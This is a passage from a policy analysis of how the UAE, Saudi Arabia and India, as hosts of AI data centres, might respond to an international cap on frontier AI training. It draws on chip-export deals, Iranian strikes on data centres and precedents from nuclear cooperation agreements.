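On 15 May 2025 Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. It would cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department justified the location by noting that nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so American cloud companies could serve them with little delay.

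That argument applies to inference. Because no user is waiting for an answer, a training run is much less tied to a place, as the Washington think tank Brookings notes in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The official case for building in Abu Dhabi has little to do with frontier training, although a campus of that size could do a great deal of it.

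G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus and leads the consortium investing in it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. In practice, the host state and the site owner are the same party, so the UAE has more control over the land, power supply and leases than a host that only issues permits.

The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate. It will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At the same cost per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost $150 billion, more than a quarter of the country's annual economic output. The two governments have reserved the computing capacity for the large American cloud companies and for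 other cloud providers they approve.

Very little of the campus exists yet. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, and in December Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two buildings for them were complete. These buildings make up only 4% of the planned campus and may not have their chips yet.

### What the UAE gave for the chips

In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The White House said that, under this commitment, the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. The UAE also promised strict measures, including closer checks on the identity of cloud customers, to keep the technology from reaching anyone else.

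The preliminary agreement of May 2025 would reportedly have allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. A recent Nvidia chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so each year's imports would use about a gigawatt, and five years' imports would fill the campus. Actual licences have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips would use about 70 megawatts, a third of the capacity of the first two buildings.

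Washington licenses the chips in instalments, so it has repeated chances to stop exports. Nearly all the chips for the campus have yet to arrive, and those already installed will need replacing within several years. Washington could also order American companies to leave, or restrict the models themselves, as it did with two of Anthropic's in mid-2026.

The UAE could in theory seize the chips on its soil, but it would then have to run them without American engineers, software support or spare parts, and it would receive no more chips. The matching investment makes seizure riskier, because it puts a large amount of Emirati money within reach of American courts and regulators.

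Brookings warns that host states may also gain leverage over the United States if American companies come to rely on foreign data centres that would be expensive to replace. The first 200 megawatts give the UAE hardly any such leverage, since they equal less than 1% of what American data centres consumed in 2025. A finished 5-gigawatt campus would equal about a sixth. The UAE would have more bargaining power over a limit once it had built the campus, so a coalition that wanted to make fewer concessions would do better to negotiate early.

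### Iranian strikes on data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and power cuts, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had picked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered in September.

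In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map that purported to show its location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

The strikes made the UAE more dependent on American protection. It already relies on American-made interceptors against missiles, and it now has to persuade investors that a $30 billion cluster next to a military target is safe. The cluster is itself a target partly because of its connection with Washington, so closer ties increase both the protection and the need for it. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences would reliably withstand a long series of attacks by cheap drones, and points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the safety of the machines.

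Air defence would be an obvious thing for the United States to offer the UAE in return for joining a limit, and a coalition of smaller countries would struggle to match it. A threat to withhold it would be less credible, because Washington could hardly leave the campus undefended while American troops were stationed nearby and American companies owned most of the chips.

Emirati officials have responded by rethinking the campus. In September, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report based on six people familiar with the plans. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first phase was expected to go ahead at its current site, with some extra protection.

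These plans may change. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final version, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the dispersal goes ahead, a single strike will do less damage, and thick concrete will reduce the need for interceptors. But each new site will need some defence, so the UAE will probably remain about as dependent on American equipment as it is now.

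### Inspecting a dispersed campus

Dispersing the data centres would do little to hide them. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among 25 sites, each would draw 200 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites as small as 10 megawatts. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so even an underground hall needs large cooling equipment with an outlet to the surface. It also needs heavy power lines.

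Dispersing the chips across 25 sites instead of one would make it harder to find out what they are doing. Inspectors would have to visit every site and learn how the sites were connected. If the links were fast enough, chips at all 25 sites could work together on one training run and finish it far sooner than any single site could. Monitoring the links would therefore be as important as counting chips. But a limit on the processing speed of each cluster would be easier to apply, because the campus would already be partly divided.

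Military data centres inside mountains would be the hardest to inspect. Few governments would let foreign inspectors into them, and an Emirati government at war with a neighbour would have especially strong reasons to refuse. Whether a coalition could exempt them depends on the cap. A cluster of 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a coalition with a cap at that level could exempt it. It would need only six days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

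The redesign would also make a military strike, the last resort in that draft, less effective. Buildings that could survive Iranian drones would be harder for anyone else to destroy, and a strike on one site would leave the others working. The war with Iran is reason enough for the UAE to make these changes, but they would also make the UAE somewhat harder to coerce.

### The San Francisco Declaration

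In November 2026 the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on AI that could easily be mistaken for a step towards a limit. The declaration came from Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. The UAE was not among the seven governments that signed the group's founding text (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025), but it had joined by June 2026 (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

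Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that its purpose is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), which draws on the US State Department's announcement, reports that the signatories agreed on definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile party a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic power. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The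 countries agreed to cooperate in protecting both, to enforce their own protective policies more strongly and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

These are political commitments. The declaration neither lists technologies that all members must control nor sets binding export limits, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration creates no treaty-like obligations and leaves specific measures to later decisions. Critics have said the same of the group as a whole, though Bean defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

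The declaration limits who may obtain the technology, but it does not limit training. A trusted American developer could train a model of any size in Abu Dhabi and comply in full. A compute cap would apply to that developer just as it would to a Chinese one. If anything, the declaration encourages development. It covers the supply chain for what the State Department calls "super intelligence", and its working groups are to promote innovation and adoption.

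The practical work still overlaps somewhat, because preventing diversion requires a government to know where chips are and who rents them, which is most of what a compute registry requires. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the State Department has also proposed a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to assess their risk. A similar system could track chips on their way to the Gulf. The UAE would therefore find it fairly easy to join a registry run by Washington and its partners.

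Sharing the same records with China would be much more awkward. The declaration lists the unauthorised exposure of data from critical infrastructure as a danger. It doesn't name China, but Beijing has taken it as hostile. ifeng reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

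### Emirati statements on AI limits

Emirati officials have supported AI safety in general terms while warning against heavy regulation. In 2023 the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. The same year the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, argued that the Middle East had fallen behind after its rulers banned the printing press, and that over-regulating AI would repeat the mistake.

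In November 2026, the UAE also joined a French-led AI safety declaration on protecting children. Speakers at the Paris Peace Forum, where France presented it, said that children must never be exposed to untested AI models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Testing a model before children use it restricts its release rather than its training, and a country that rents out computing capacity would lose almost nothing from it.

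These texts and remarks are compatible with almost any position on a cap, a registry or a pause. The chip deal is better evidence of the government's priorities because it required a sacrifice. The UAE chose American chips over Chinese partnerships and accepted conditions on who could use the chips.

### If Washington backs a limit and Beijing does not

If the United States and its allies capped frontier training while China stayed out, American companies would have to obey the cap in Abu Dhabi as they did at home. Because those companies would control most of the chips there, large runs would stop whether or not the UAE signed. Refusing to sign would preserve only the training that G42 could do on its own chips, under licences that the United States could withdraw.

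Under a limit on frontier training, the UAE would keep most of its income from the campus, because the campus is meant mainly to serve users across the region. A training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost the country little at first and more as the campus grew.

A lower cap would affect the country's own models. Falcon 180B, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that makes:

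6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have permitted Falcon, but a cap of 10²⁴ would not have. The UAE would probably fight harder over the choice between these caps than over losing a foreign developer's largest runs, since it has spent years trying to become an AI producer.

If the UAE refused to join, Washington could punish it by issuing no more chip licences, which would leave most of the campus without chips. China would have a motive to help, but it has few chips to spare, and buying them would break the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China. The UAE would also find it hard to attract Chinese developers as customers, because American rules already restrict their use of advanced chips abroad.

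The UAE would therefore almost certainly join. It has accepted comparable limits before, by renouncing uranium enrichment in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States and by adopting the global minimum tax. It would bargain over what it received in return, and could reasonably ask for air defence, a firm schedule of chip deliveries and access to the best American models. A pause would be harder to accept than a cap, but a country whose site mostly runs inference could tolerate one.

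Washington might also restrict frontier training in the Gulf even without an international limit. Brookings says the question for American policy is which kinds of work can safely take place in which countries, and the dangers it lists include sabotage and the theft of model parameters. If the US government kept the most valuable training runs at home, the UAE would lose this business anyway and could no longer offer to give it up in return for something.

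### If Washington and Beijing both back it

If China were part of the agreement, the UAE would have nowhere else to buy chips in large numbers. Control of the chips already in the country would not change, and both the United States, its main protector, and China, one of its largest trading partners, could penalise it for refusing to join. The UAE would join, and the negotiation would be about two problems that a purely American limit would not raise.

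The restriction on chip production in the draft by Scher and colleagues would threaten the UAE's planned growth. It would spare the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi but put the other 4.8 gigawatts at risk. If the coalition allocated new chips according to installed capacity, the UAE would get very few, so it would argue for a share based on its announced plans. Countries that had already built their data centres would have good reason to oppose this.

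The other problem is that the same draft would bring Chinese inspectors into large data centres, including one near an air base that American troops use. The UAE might not object, but it would need Washington's consent, and its commitments under the chip deal and the San Francisco Declaration were designed to keep China away from such places. Inspectors from other countries could make the visits instead, or remote monitoring could replace some of them. Either arrangement would have to satisfy Beijing that an American-run site in the Gulf was not secretly training a larger model.

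An agreement between the United States and China might help the UAE loosen its promise to cut AI ties with China. The promise would be harder to justify if Washington were enforcing a treaty jointly with Beijing, and the UAE could try to have it relaxed. The UAE would have a better chance of this than of becoming a neutral host for computing infrastructure that neither power trusted the other to hold. It has the land, money and energy, but the machines would be within range of Iranian drones, and China would hardly consider the location neutral.

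### If Washington opposes it

This case is the closest to current American policy, given Trump's opposition to global AI regulation. A limit could still come from middle powers, with or without China. The UAE could physically enforce it, because G42 controls the buildings and the state could cut the power. But the UAE would be ordering American companies to stop work that their government wanted to continue, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the chips that the rest of the campus depends on.

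The UAE would gain little by staying outside the limit. It could keep its frontier business, and it might attract developers from member countries who wanted to avoid the restrictions. There would probably be few of them, because the leading American companies would already be free to train at home.

The coalition could best put pressure on the UAE by restricting imports of AI services, as in the middle-power plan. Most of India's 1.4 billion people live within the 3,200-kilometre radius that the campus is supposed to serve. If India joined and blocked those services, the campus would lose much of the business that justified its location. European restrictions would hurt less, since data centres in Europe can serve European customers more quickly. China could add pressure through its wider trade with the UAE, particularly in oil.

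Even with India in the coalition, the UAE would probably stay out. It could look for other customers for its computing capacity, but it could not replace the American chips or get the same protection against Iran from the coalition. It might sign a statement of general principles if the United States did not object. A registry would be the most it could realistically join, because G42 already has to report on its chips to the American government. Passing those reports to other countries would require permission from the American government, and probably from the American companies whose customers the reports describe.

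## Saudi Arabia: a host that resisted the nuclear terms its neighbour accepted

Saudi Arabia needs American chips as much as the UAE does, but it has been slower to accept American conditions. In 2009 the UAE promised Washington that it would not enrich uranium on its soil. For more than a decade Saudi Arabia refused to do the same, and in July 2026 it signed a nuclear agreement that does not rule out enrichment. These two agreements are the closest record of how Gulf states respond when a supplier asks them to give up part of a sensitive technology.

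### Humain's data centres in late 2026

Humain, the state's AI company, leads the largest Saudi projects. Its owners are the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and the oil company Aramco, which holds 49% according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The state therefore controls both the site owner and the permits, as in Abu Dhabi.

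Builders have started on only a small part of what Humain has announced. In September, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that construction had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. A 6-gigawatt campus had only an early infrastructure contract, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh at an estimated cost of $1 billion, with an option to double the capacity (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

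Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). In October, Humain agreed with Nvidia to add up to 84 megawatts of AI computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Humain is also expanding with those two American suppliers, and that Amazon planned to open its own Saudi cloud region in 2026.

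The 84 megawatts would hold about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). At that ratio the American customer would get about 16,000. The first chips, Blackwell Ultras, are roughly two and a half times as fast as H100s, so 16,000 of them equal about 40,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them a week, one of 10²⁶ ten weeks and one of 10²⁷ two years. The highest proposed cap would therefore not affect this customer, but a cap of 10²⁵ would rule out any serious attempt at frontier training.

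American approvals have also been much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the same limit it set for G42. That is less than 6% of the 600,000 chips in Humain's largest programme, and the October plan alone would use most of an allowance that size.

Saudi Arabia is meanwhile building power connections well before most of the chips arrive. On 8 November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies reports that $293 million of this will pay for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for substations and power lines that could supply a gigawatt. A limit signed now would cost the kingdom little current income, because few chips are there. But the spare power capacity would let it expand quickly if other countries restricted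 training and it did not. A coalition would therefore do better to negotiate early, as with the UAE.

### Data centres under foreign law

In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that it would create "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil that operate under another country's law. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government under a bilateral agreement, and an extended hub would let an approved company operate on a similar basis. In a virtual hub, a Saudi company would serve foreign clients and remain under Saudi jurisdiction, but the clients' home law would govern their data, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*.

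Part of the law's appeal was access to chips. Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American export rules then restricted, because a foreign operator would keep legal control of them. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, similarly reported that data embassies could let the United States control computing on Saudi soil and keep it from China. But in May 2025 Washington scrapped the planned restrictions, and Nvidia announced a first shipment of 18,000 chips before the law had passed.

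The draft then appears to have stalled. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says the government has not enacted it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a series of Saudi AI policies and consultations issued since March 2026 but does not include the hub law. Saudi Arabia may need the law less now that chips are arriving under ordinary licences.

If the kingdom revived the law, the effect on a training limit would depend on the guest country. An American cap could apply inside an American hub with little Saudi involvement. The law would cause difficulty if Saudi Arabia joined a limit and the guest country did not. A state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but Saudi Arabia's agreement with the guest country would also be binding. Saudi Arabia might then be required to allow the coalition an inspection that it had promised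 the guest country it would block.

A virtual hub could obstruct even a compute registry if the client's home law prevented the Saudi company from disclosing who used its chips. The coalition would need each host to agree that a training limit takes priority over any hub arrangement, and this agreement would be much easier to get before the first hub opened. The law would change less for American companies, because the US government already claims authority over them abroad.

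### What the UAE gave up in 2009

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share to less than 5% for ordinary reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons. The same machines can produce both, and reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can also provide material for a bomb. American law requires a cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement, before American companies can export reactors and certain other nuclear goods.

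The UAE had decided in 2008 to buy its nuclear fuel abroad instead of making it. *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. Congress, 2009), which contains the treaty and accompanying documents, shows how this policy became an obligation. The two governments signed a first version in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to add the explicit ban in Article 7 of the final text, which forbids the UAE to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel on its territory. No American partner had previously accepted such an obligation in this type of agreement. If the UAE broke it, the United States could end cooperation and demand its equipment back, but would then have to pay the UAE the fair market value.

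The UAE also agreed to bring the Additional Protocol into force before any American nuclear exports. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to places where a government has declared no nuclear activity. In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. The UAE now has four reactors at Barakah, which a South Korean company built.

The agreement contains an equal-terms clause, modelled on one in the 1981 US agreement with Egypt. The United States confirms that the UAE's terms will be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for full details and for talks on amending its own agreement so that the terms are equal again.

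DW quotes the researcher Nour Eid as saying that the UAE reserved the right to renegotiate, but the treaty only obliges Washington to consult, and any amendment needs US consent. The United States can also withhold details of its agreement with a neighbour if that agreement requires secrecy. The Saudi agreement comes with two confidential letters, so the UAE may be unable to find out exactly what Saudi Arabia obtained.

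### How Saudi Arabia got better terms

Saudi Arabia approved plans for two large reactors in 2017 and said in 2023 that it wanted to develop the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. Its talks with Washington lasted more than a decade and stalled over American demands that the kingdom renounce enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* describes the Saudi position that the kingdom should keep every enrichment right it has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

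The Trump administration gave way first, telling Congress in November 2025 that it would not insist on the Additional Protocol. Ministers signed the agreement in July 2026.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned on its territory | Possible if both governments agree after a two-year study |
| Level of enrichment | None | Up to 5% at first, up to 20% after a further study |
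| Inspections beyond the basic rules | Additional Protocol, covering the whole country | Only at sites of cooperation with the United States |
| Suppliers | Free to buy elsewhere | An agreed list that favours American companies |
| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

Saudi Arabia has not yet gained a right to enrich uranium with American help, which would require Washington's written agreement. One option is a plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if a study came out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. The kingdom seems to have accepted a delay rather than the ban that the UAE accepted.

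In return, Saudi Arabia gave Washington commercial preference. The deal provides for American-designed AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association believes the administration wanted American companies to benefit, but cautions that the list of suppliers may include foreign companies and doesn't guarantee any American sales.

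The day after the announcement, Trump wrote that the deal was subject to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. He also said there would be no enrichment, as FDD's *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports. The signed text contains neither condition, and on 24 August the administration sent it to Congress unchanged. Saudi Arabia, which wants an irreversible path to a Palestinian state before it recognises Israel, avoided a public argument. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the kingdom would wait for the administration to give in.

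The agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress blocks it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast in early December that it would take effect by the end of the month. The White House still says cooperation will begin only if Saudi Arabia joins the accords. Democrats won both chambers in November and could obstruct cooperation from January. Saudi Arabia has therefore won better terms on paper, but it still has no power reactors 17 years after the UAE signed its agreement.

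### The threat to buy elsewhere

Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia if talks with Washington failed. A commentator close to the royal court repeated the threat a week after the deal was announced, according to the law firm Steptoe. The threat was believable for reactors because Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies had been asked to bid.

The threat was much less believable for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite existing nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines discourage such sales to countries without the Additional Protocol. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, which it could not do if the customer made its own. US officials still made a large concession, so they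 either took the threat more seriously than this evidence warrants or mainly wanted the contracts.

For chips, the threat would be weaker still. China has few to spare, and AMD needs American licences just as Nvidia does.

Saudi Arabia could also wait for reactors, because it had plenty of oil to burn and a reactor bought in 2026 would be about as useful as one bought in 2010. A computing company that waited even three years would lose customers and have outdated chips. Delay, the tactic that worked best in the nuclear talks, would therefore hurt the kingdom in talks about computing, although it could still press for concessions in the last months before a deadline.

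### Equal terms for early members

The nuclear record suggests that a host may get better terms by refusing the first offer, if it can tolerate the delay. That is a problem for a coalition that wants hosts to join quickly. The UAE would repeat its mistake if it accepted a strict limit and Saudi Arabia later obtained a looser one, so Emirati officials would probably ask for a stronger equal-terms clause this time.

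An automatic clause could also help the coalition refuse late demands. Suppose it has promised $1 billion each to four hosts, and a fifth holds out for $3 billion. Without the clause, agreeing would cost $3 billion. With it, agreeing would cost $11 billion, because the coalition would also have to pay the other four another $2 billion each. The fifth host would therefore have less reason to expect the coalition to agree. But the clause would also make it hard to grant an exception to a host whose costs really were higher.

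The 2009 clause did not have this effect, because it only required Washington to hold talks with the UAE if it offered Saudi Arabia more. A useful clause for a training limit would have to apply automatically and cover any secret letters. It would also have to define equal treatment, since the same cap could stop one country's business without affecting another's.

Washington already appears to treat the two neighbours alike on chips, having given G42 and Humain matching licences. This may reduce their incentive to undercut each other, but it also means any exemption for one would immediately interest the other.

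### What Saudi Arabia would probably accept

Saudi Arabia has refused to renounce enrichment, kept foreign bidders in contention and accepted American security conditions for chips. It was also slow to accept closer inspection. Until 2024 it kept an IAEA arrangement designed for states with little or no nuclear material, despite repeated requests to change it. More recently it joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a policy forum that does not restrict training, and attended its first meeting as a member in June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026). Unlike the UAE, it was not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration.

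We can only infer from these choices how Saudi Arabia would respond to a training limit. If Washington backed a cap, Saudi Arabia would probably join, because Humain could not grow without American licences. It would be more likely than the UAE to delay and to refuse to give up frontier training permanently. The five-year cap with a review that Finke proposes resembles the nuclear terms Saudi Arabia accepted, while the unlimited ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues resembles the terms it refused.

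The United States asked its Gulf partners to renounce uranium enrichment while continuing to enrich uranium itself. Saudi Arabia would have less reason to object to a training cap on these grounds, because the cap would bind American developers too. The objection would apply again to any plan that let the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, or gave Washington and Beijing a veto over Saudi training runs.

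Inspections may be harder to agree on than the cap. Saudi Arabia accepted nuclear inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where it cooperates with the United States. The computing equivalent would be to inspect only data centres with American chips. That would cover most of the relevant computing power at present, since there are few alternatives to those chips. But inspectors could not follow up evidence of an undeclared cluster, and more computing power would escape inspection if Chinese chips became plentiful.

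Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia would want its share of new chips to be based on its plans rather than its installed capacity. It might accept a smaller share if the United States offered firm chip deliveries or help with air defence, but the nuclear talks suggest that American officials might add demands, including recognition of Israel. If the training limit depended on settling that question, Saudi Arabia might not sign for a long time.

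If Washington opposed the limit, Saudi Arabia would almost certainly stay out, for the same reasons as the UAE. Its unused power connections would also let it host customers who left countries that had joined.

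## India: a large host that gained from staying outside a treaty

India has gone further than Saudi Arabia in resisting nuclear rules. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested nuclear weapons and still won access to civil nuclear trade in 2008. This history is the best reason to expect India would let others sign a training limit first and ask for better terms later. But India imports its AI chips, and foreign companies are paying for many of its largest sites, so waiting would be riskier this time.

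### Large pledges and few finished buildings

The biggest foreign project is Google's $15 billion AI hub at Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh. In October 2026 excavators were still clearing forest and farmland on the 600-acre site, according to *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The hub will have three campuses, as Dhruvaraj reports in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (2026), and the first phase should open in 2028. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, $15 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt.

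Microsoft has also pledged $17.5 billion by 2029, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity from the Tata group, with room to grow to a gigawatt. A government briefing, PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), put India's existing cloud data-centre capacity at about 1,280 megawatts, with nearly $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced. Much of the existing capacity runs ordinary websites and business software, so it is a poor measure of how many AI chips India has.

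Local opposition could slow construction. Activists in Andhra Pradesh want a moratorium on new data centres until independent experts have published environmental and social assessments. They object to the sites' use of land, water and electricity, so a limit on training would not satisfy them.

### A tax holiday until 2047

The 2026 budget exempted foreign cloud companies from Indian tax until 2047 on income from global services they run through Indian data centres. To qualify, a company must buy data-centre services from an Indian company and sell to Indian users through an Indian reseller, so domestic profits remain taxable. It may not own or operate the machines. Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026) concludes that a foreign company that rented space and brought its own servers would probably not qualify.

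If the Indian operator is a subsidiary of the foreign company, the tax authorities would accept a declared profit of 15% of its costs without detailed checks, according to PIB. A subsidiary that spent $200 million on hosting a training run would declare a profit of $30 million and, at a company tax rate of about 25%, pay about $7.5 million in tax. If a cap ended the run and the same chips served users instead, India would lose almost no tax.

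In May, *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala, 2026) noted that the law left several questions open. Parliament passed a looser version in August (ANI, *Parliament Clears Taxation Bill; No UPI MDR for Small Traders*, 2026). The Indian operator may now lease the infrastructure instead of owning it, and the government no longer has to approve each foreign company and data centre by name (Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor, *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, 2026).

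Investors wanted India to drop the approvals, but a list of approved sites and their foreign customers would have helped it start a compute registry. Tax filings could partly replace that list. The original law required foreign companies to submit the information the government prescribed, which could include details of their chips and customers.

### The home market

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. Data centres could keep serving these users under a training cap. Dhruvaraj reports that Google intends its hub to help scale AI applications, including Indian-language tools.

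These users do not yet bring in much money. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans. Even so, a data centre in India that lost a training customer would be more likely to find other work for its machines than one in a small country.

A low cap would still affect India's own developers. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that trains on chips subsidised by the government, released a model with 105 billion parameters in 2026. Only about 10 billion of them work on any one token, and the model learned from about 12 trillion tokens, so training took roughly:

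6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow this run with American and Chinese approval, but its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out a successor that used 40% more compute. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a successor that used about 14 times as much compute as this run.

### What India has said about AI limits

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, which sets no limit on training. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that AI would help the world only if developers shared it and opened their code. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

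India joined Pax Silica at the same summit and in November signed the San Francisco Declaration, which gives it no automatic access to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026).

At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said AI governance must preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. He also said that developing countries could not take part meaningfully until they had closed their gaps in capacity, and that the UN was the right place for these talks (Prokerala, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027 (ANI, *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026).

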